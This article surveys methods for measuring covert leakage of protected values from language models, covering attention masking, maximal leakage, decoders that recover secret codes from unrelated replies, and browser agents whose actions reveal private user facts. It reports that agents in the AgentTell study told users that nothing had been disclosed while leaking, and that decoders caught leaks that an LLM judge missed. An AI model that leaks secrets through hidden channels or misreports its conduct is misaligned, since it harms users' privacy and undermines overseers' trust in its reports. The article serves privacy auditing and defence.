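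The verifier can't attend to the proposer's notes, but it can attend to the public statement, which the model processed with the notes in its context. For each token, the model computes hidden states, lists of numbers that later tokens draw on through attention. The hidden states for "There are 51 pens" depend on the notes before it, even if the wording stays the same. Some information about the notes can therefore reach the verifier through the hidden states of the public statement.

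To test this explanation, Lorup also blocked attention from the public statements to the private notes and scored the texts again. Δ was exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. Lorup acknowledges that the design partly guarantees this result. With both steps blocked, the notes can't affect the scored tokens, so the calculation is the same whichever notes are present. The test is still a useful check, because a fault in the original mask or the length matching would have made some scores differ. But it doesn't show how the system would behave if the verifier received only the words of the statement. Blocking the extra connections also changed more than 99 percent of the scores for the actual notes.

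Other experiments support the idea that hidden text can leave traces in a model's later computation even if the model never repeats it, as with Lorup's canaries. In *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, Ramesh (2026) studied Kimi Linear, a model that compresses part of the conversation into a running memory of fixed size. In 40 invented conversations, Ramesh masked the attention entries for one record that the model was supposed to forget. The model then did not produce the record's exact value in any of them. But an attacker who already had a candidate value and could read the model's probabilities could still distinguish the masked model from one that had never processed the record, with an AUC of 0.740.

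The trace persisted because the record had already changed the running memory and how the model processed later messages. When Ramesh returned to a saved state from before the record and reran the rest of the conversation, the result matched that of a model that had never seen the record. Fu and colleagues transferred the running memory from one conversation to another with the same public text, and the model's later decisions shifted.

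A developer could close this route in Lorup's system by giving the verifier only the text of the public statement in a new context, so that the model would compute the hidden states without the notes.

### Influence and disclosure

A high influence rate does not mean that the verifier could state what the notes contain. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) applied a similar measure to conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. It compared the probability of each reply with and without attention to the other speaker's earlier messages. On average, the persuaders' messages contributed 1.70 bits (about 1.2 nats) per token to predicting the replies. This is many times the average change in Lorup's experiment, although the methods differ, and it occurred in ordinary conversations where nobody was protecting an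 answer.

The measure can also miss an obvious disclosure. Suppose the proposer copies the answer from its notes into its public statement. Lorup's test keeps that statement fixed, so the verifier sees the answer whichever notes are in the context. If the verifier repeats the answer, the probability may be almost the same either way, and Δ may be close to zero. This is reasonable for a test of whether private notes influence the verifier beyond the public words. But a tutor's pupil receives only the words, so the test would exclude the route by which the tutor could give the answer away.

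For a tutor, one should instead score the tutor's own reply twice, once with the reference answer in its context and once without. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (Flemings, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) did this for models answering medical questions with a research abstract in the context. It took the absolute difference between each token's two log-probabilities and summed these differences over the whole reply.

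The researchers compared GPT-Neo, whose training data included medical abstracts of this kind, with OPT, a model of equal size whose training data did not. The table shows the results when they amplified the abstract's effect on the replies. The overlap column counts replies with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against the abstract.

| Model | Replies with high overlap, out of 1,000 | Influence of the abstract, in nats per reply |
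|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 622 | 77.91 |
| OPT | 494 | 97.95 |

GPT-Neo's replies overlapped more with the abstracts than OPT's did, but the abstracts in its context influenced it less. Flemings and colleagues attribute this to GPT-Neo's training, since a model that has already learned the material depends less on the context. Without amplification, OPT again had the higher influence scores, while the overlap counts (268 and 251) were too close to distinguish the models.

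Likewise, a tutor that would have written "51" without the answer key gets a low influence score, as it should.

All these likelihood tests require access to the probability of each token in a text the tester chooses. Flemings and colleagues used open models because providers of closed ones restrict this access. Lorup's results come from a single author and one line of 7-billion-parameter models, so the influence rates may be quite different in other systems.

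## Protected values recovered from unrelated replies

A similarity score compares one output with one reference answer, so it misses leaks like the tutor's longer encouragement when the correct option was B. Detecting this kind of leak requires changing the answer and checking whether the replies change with it. The counterfactual likelihood test in the previous section also swaps the hidden text, but it needs token probabilities, and a pupil sees only the replies.

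### How much a reply's length can reveal

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, propose a measure for such cases, which they call maximal leakage. It compares the best guess someone can make after seeing an output with the best guess they could make without it. If x stands for the possible answers and y for the possible outputs, then in bits:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x)

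For each output, one takes the highest probability that any answer gives it. The measure is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities.

Suppose a tutor's reply is long 80 percent of the time when the answer is A and 30 percent of the time when it is B.

| | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Higher of the two | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The sum is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, and log₂ 1.5 is 0.585 bits. If A and B are equally likely, a pupil with no other information guesses right half the time. Guessing A after a long reply and B after a short one raises this to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75 percent, or 1.5 times the original rate, even if the replies share no words with the answer.

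If the length did not depend on the answer, the sum would be 1 and the leakage would be zero. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is zero only when the output and the secret are independent. They also show that an output with two possible values leaks at most one bit.

The formula doesn't include how common each answer is. If A were correct 90 percent of the time, the pupil's best guess would be A after either kind of reply, so the length would not help. The leakage would still be 0.585 bits, because the measure takes the worst case over everything the reader might want to guess. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely answers, and the tutor's replies follow A's pattern for nine of them and B's pattern for the tenth. The chance of guessing correctly then rises from 10 to 15 percent, again a factor of 1.5.

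Mutual information is only 0.19 bits in the original example. Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020) argue in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* that mutual information understates how much a side channel helps an attacker. If replies were long 60 percent of the time for A and 40 percent for B, a pupil could guess correctly 60 percent of the time instead of 50. Mutual information would be 0.03 bits, while maximal leakage would be 0.26 bits. Wu and colleagues found a significant gap between the two measures in a real side channel, the time a program takes to decrypt messages with a private key.

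A weak pattern becomes more useful for guessing as replies accumulate. With the 80 and 30 percent rates, a pupil can guess correctly 84 percent of the time from three independent replies about the same question, and 96 percent of the time from ten. A pupil with one reply to each of 20 different questions would average 15 correct answers instead of the 10 expected by chance. Issa and colleagues show that leakage adds up over independent pairs of secret and output, so the 20 replies leak 11.7 bits. The chance of getting all 20 right rises from about one in a million to one in 315.

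Maximal leakage is easy to estimate for two reply lengths but not for whole texts. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and also as the rarest answer gets rarer. Small samples make the estimate too high. Suppose a tutor leaks nothing and writes long replies half the time, whether the answer is A or B, but a sample of 100 replies per answer contains 53 long ones for A and 47 for B. The sum is then 1.06, which gives an estimated leak of 0.08 bits. If every full text counts as a separate output and no text repeats, the formula gives the maximum of one bit for any tutor.

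### Training a decoder on the replies

When researchers can't list the possible outputs, they can train a model, called a decoder, to guess the protected value from replies. They train it on replies whose protected value they know, then test it on new ones. Its success gives a lower bound on the leakage, since a better decoder might recover more.

Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a random code and told them not to reveal, hint at or encode it. The models disclosed no code in response to 160 direct requests, although those tests used only four codes of one or two digits. The researchers then sent prompts that never mention the code, such as a request for 20 random numbers with as many digits as the code. For each code length, they drew 1,000 codes and collected ten replies per prompt for each code. They trained decoders, mostly small open language models, to recover the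 code from the replies, using most of the codes for training and a tenth for testing.

| Code length | Best result | Models | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100% of codes | six of the eight | 10% |
| 2 digits | 100% of codes | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% of codes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of single digits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

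The attacker needed a chain of prompts to reach 82 percent. The first prompt asks for 100 random four-digit numbers, and the decoder guesses the code's first digit from the reply. The next prompt asks for 100 numbers that start with the guessed digit, and so on. Without the chain, the best result for Claude Opus 4.6 was 44 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chain lowered the result from 44 to 23 percent.

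Fairoze and colleagues also report channel entropy, which measures how uncertain the decoder remains about the code. For each digit position, they average −log₂ of the probability the decoder gave the true digit over the test codes, then sum across positions. A decoder that gives every digit the same probability scores 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit code, while a perfect decoder scores zero. The lowest values for two-digit codes were 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 for Claude Opus 4.6. Subtracting these from 6.64 gives lower bounds on the mutual information between the code and the replies of about 6.1 bits for Gemini and 4.6 for Claude.

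A decoder can score worse than 6.64 bits if it is confidently wrong. In one test, GPT-5.4 nano's channel entropy was between 10.65 and 11.52 bits. This means the decoder was bad, but it doesn't prove that the replies contained no information.

Fairoze and colleagues say that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast never exceeded chance at four or more digits. But they also report that for eight-digit codes, decoders found the first digit more than 30 percent of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano (19 percent). Grok 4.1 Fast therefore apparently leaked something about the first digit.

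### What the best case leaves out

For each model and code length, the researchers report the most successful combination of prompt, decoder and number of replies, and choosing the best of many combinations inflates the score. If someone tried 100 independent but useless combinations on 100 codes each, the best would typically get about 18 percent of the digits right instead of 10. Selection could therefore explain the 19 percent, but not the recovery of 82 percent of whole codes.

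In the two-digit test, every code in the test set also appeared in the decoder's training data, with different replies. This is realistic, since an attacker can train on all 100 possible codes. But when the researchers tested a decoder on ten two-digit codes missing from its training data, it got only 43 percent of the digits right for Claude Opus 4.6 under the same instruction to the model, and 70 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four-digit result is stronger in this respect, because the chained decoders were also tested on codes missing from their training data.

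Leakage depends even more on the prompt. Replies to requests for lists or grids of random numbers leaked the most, while recipes, trivia quizzes and short creative paragraphs leaked nothing detectable about two-digit codes from any model. A tutor's explanation of photosynthesis is much more like a recipe than a list of random numbers.

### Removing the digits

A model could also reveal its code by writing it more often than other numbers. To rule this out, Fairoze and colleagues deleted every digit from the replies and trained decoders on what was left. They used a one-digit code and 178 prompts real people had sent to a chatbot. The decoders used reply length, 22 style features, or embeddings. The table gives the percentage of 80 test cases in which each decoder identified the code. Guessing would get 10 percent.

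| Model | Counting digits | Length, digits removed | Style, digits removed | Embedding, digits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 57.5 | 36.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8 | 41.3 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11.3 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Removing the digits hardly changed the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the embedding decoder's accuracy fell from 62.5 to 61.3 percent. GPT-5.4 nano, which seemed safe with longer codes, also leaked. The length decoder beat guessing for all six models tested this way, but the strongest signal varied by model. Embeddings were the best source for Claude Opus 4.6 but useless for GPT-5.4. An auditor who tried only embeddings would have missed GPT-5.4's leak, although reply length revealed its secret four times as often as guessing would.

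Embeddings are useful here even though they fail as a similarity score. The decoder learns from examples what the embeddings of replies look like when the secret is 7, rather than checking whether a reply's embedding is close to that of "7".

As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the secrets among the replies and retrained the decoders. None of the 42 results was significantly better than guessing, so the decoders do not find patterns in noise. However, this baseline cannot rule out that some prompts occurred more often with some secrets. A decoder could then have predicted the secret by identifying the prompt, and shuffling would have removed that pattern too. A run with the same pairing of prompts and secrets, but with the secret withheld from the model, would show whether this happened.

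It is also unclear why the replies to these everyday prompts leaked the secret when the recipes and quizzes did not. The secret here had one digit instead of two, and the decoders were different. Either difference could explain this.

### A decoder against a judge

Another experiment compared a decoder with an LLM judge at deciding whether a given fact had been in a model's context. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote emails and other texts for an invented user, with a random selection of 15 facts about that user in its context. The judge looked for explicit repetition of the given fact in the texts.

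| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Judge | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |
| Decoder, set to the judge's false-positive rate | 14.0% | 2.4% | 0.116 |

The advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so guessing scores zero. The decoder's advantage of 0.319 is more than five times the judge's 0.058, but part of the gap comes from how readily each reports a fact. When the decoder is limited to the judge's false-positive rate, its advantage is about twice the judge's.

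In one email about changes in productivity at work, the model mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, which both the judge and the decoder detected. Only the decoder detected that the context also said the user had read two books about adoption, which the email never mentions. The decoder had to be given this fact and could only detect whether it had been in the context. The results come from a single user profile. They show that the judge missed some of the context's influence on the email, but someone reading the email would not have learned about the books.

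### Avoiding the protected value

Fairoze and colleagues propose that models leak codes by avoiding them, an effect they call suppression. A model that must keep 47 private leaves 47 out of its lists of "random" numbers, and the gap gives it away. They measure it as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the code) / (how often an even random draw would produce it)

so a model that never writes the code scores 1.

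Such gaps are easier to use because models pick some numbers more often than others. If models drew evenly, a list of 20 numbers from the 99 permitted two-digit codes would leave out about 81 harmless codes as well as the secret, and about 13 harmless codes would still be missing after ten lists. But if a model normally includes 47 in nearly every list, one list without it is a strong clue. Fairoze and colleagues found that models with higher user ratings wrote less varied digits, though the correlation across eight models loses significance if either of two models is left out.

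Two results support the explanation. The decoder could not recover other numbers of the same length that were in the context but that the model had not been told to protect. Suppression and leakage also had a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. That correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't, since there was no clear relationship among the three leaky models in a narrower comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its code less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

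The wording of the instruction also made a large difference for some models. These are the percentages of digits recovered from two-digit codes, with 10 percent expected from guessing:

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | "Keep it private" | PIN in a memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 70 | 69 | 66 |

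For the first two models, more strongly worded instructions to protect the code made it easier to recover. The researchers trained the decoder only on replies under the standard instruction, so the low figures for the casual wording may be partly because the signal looked different there. But they also report that the casual wording caused almost no suppression, which fits their explanation.

Suppression cannot fully explain the leakage. Before the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think was trained to follow instructions, its channel entropy for two-digit codes was already 2.91 bits, far below the 6.64 bits of a decoder that learns nothing. Later training reduced it to 1.37 bits. A model without such training has little reason to avoid a number just because its prompt says to, and it may simply have repeated the code. Avoiding a digit also doesn't obviously explain why the length of a reply would reveal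 it.

Words may leak in a similar way. Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. A second model then received two stories written with different secrets and had to choose which story matched a given word. It often chose correctly, and did so more often when the writer was a larger model from the same family. Giving the writer a decoy concept to focus on shifted some of the leakage from the secret to the decoy.

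Holtzman also found that reversing the second model's choice often reveals the secret. A guesser that is right 30 percent of the time between two stories is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, provided that someone has checked whether it is usually right or usually wrong. An audit that checks only for accuracy above 50 percent would miss this leak.

### Leaks through an action

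A model that operates other software can reveal a value by what it does. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models that control a web browser. Each model first did a task on a website that contained a private fact about the user. It then did a task on another website, which offered one option for each possible value of that fact and a general option that completed the task equally well. The user had instructed the model not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details.

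For example, a model might read in a staff directory that the user is a nurse, then visit a site that offers resources for developers, clinicians and educators, along with general resources. If the model opens the clinicians' page, the site's owner can infer the user's occupation.

Some models might open that page anyway, so the researchers also ran the second task alone. Their leakage score, in percentage points, is

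100 × (rate of the matching action with the secret − rate of the same action without it)

averaged over the possible secrets. The run without the secret is the baseline. The average score per model ranged from 53.4 to 65.7. Models that held a secret chose the matching option in 61.1 percent of sessions. They chose any given option in only 1.2 percent of sessions when a different secret applied, so a fixed preference can't explain the result.

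In 34.5 percent of the leaking sessions, the final reply assured the user that no personal details or account information had been disclosed, so judging the models by their words would have been misleading. The site's log shows the leak because the request names the clinicians' page, which makes the action much easier to interpret than a shift in reply length.

The choice wasn't always a clear mistake either. The task in the occupation example was to "take the user to the resources most relevant to them", and a clinician might have preferred the clinicians' page. This affects how much blame the model deserves, but the site's owner learns the user's occupation either way.

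### When the interval includes zero

GPT-5.6 Luna had a leakage score of 5.0 for the size of the user's bank balance, with a 95 percent interval from −10.8 to 20.8. The interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish a leak. But it also includes a 20-point rise in matching actions, which would matter to the user. As Shahriar and colleagues point out, such an interval doesn't rule out a side channel.

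A model can leak a secret and still score exactly zero, because the score counts only matching actions and averages over secrets. Suppose the balance is either high or low, and a model without this information picks "high" half the time and "low" half the time. A model with the information always picks "low" when the balance is low, which scores +50, and always picks the general option when the balance is high, which scores −50. The average is zero, but the action reveals the balance every time. Maximal leakage, which compares all the actions, would be one bit.

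Some intervals in the study have zero width. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the option matching the user's health provider, so its score was 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. The researchers compute intervals by repeatedly resampling the recorded sessions, and if every session has the same result, every sample does too. As with the clean tests discussed earlier, 60 sessions without a leak can't rule out a leak rate of a few percent.

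### When a reader could use the pattern

In the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, the attacker had the advantage of knowing which model held the code, how long the code was, and that an instruction named it as secret. They could also send the same public model thousands of prompts with codes of their own to learn what its replies look like for each code. Four thousand training replies, about the minimum for two digits, cost $53.68 from Claude Opus 4.6, while the 200,000 for the four-digit chain cost almost $5,000. The attacker pays this once per model and can then use the decoder on anyone's assistant that runs on that model.

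A worked solution is harder to recover than a numeric code. The decoders choose among ten digits at each position, or detect whether a known fact is present. A page of reasoning has no such fixed set of options, and Fairoze and colleagues did not try to recover free text. A multiple-choice answer is closer to their experiments because it has only a few possible values.

But the length of a tutor's reply also depends on the question. Suppose replies are on average 40 words longer when the answer is B than when it is A, while differences between questions give the lengths a standard deviation of 100 words. If the lengths follow a bell curve, a pupil who guesses from the length of one reply will be right about 58 percent of the time. Asking again about the same question helps only if the pupil knows how long replies to that question usually are.

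A pupil who can query the tutor's model thousands of times could usually ask it to solve the exercise, which is easier. Using a side channel is worthwhile only if the pupil can't work out the protected value directly, as with a random code, or if reading the pattern takes no extra effort. A model trained on many of a tutor's replies might meet the second condition, because it could learn a link between reply length and answer during ordinary training, without anyone looking for it.

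Real observers can exploit length in some settings. *Whisper Leak* (2025) inferred the topics of encrypted conversations with language models from packet sizes and timing, because encryption hid the words but not their length. Sending at least five tokens at a time was a highly effective defence for most models. This hides the topic from someone watching the network, but a tutor's pupil would still receive the whole reply and could count its words.

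Outputs that vary little leak less. In Holtzman's experiments, short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word because the models told one of a few stock jokes whatever the word was. A tutor limited to a fixed set of short replies would also leak less, though choosing among 16 replies could still reveal up to four bits.

Developers can look for such patterns more easily than pupils can, because they can run the same question many times with different keys and compare the lengths, formats and actions of the replies. Using the same question removes the variation between questions. Marking a wrong option as correct could distort the test, since a model that notices the error may write a longer reply to address it. Reordering the options so that the correct one moves from A to B keeps the key correct and shows whether the letter affects the reply.
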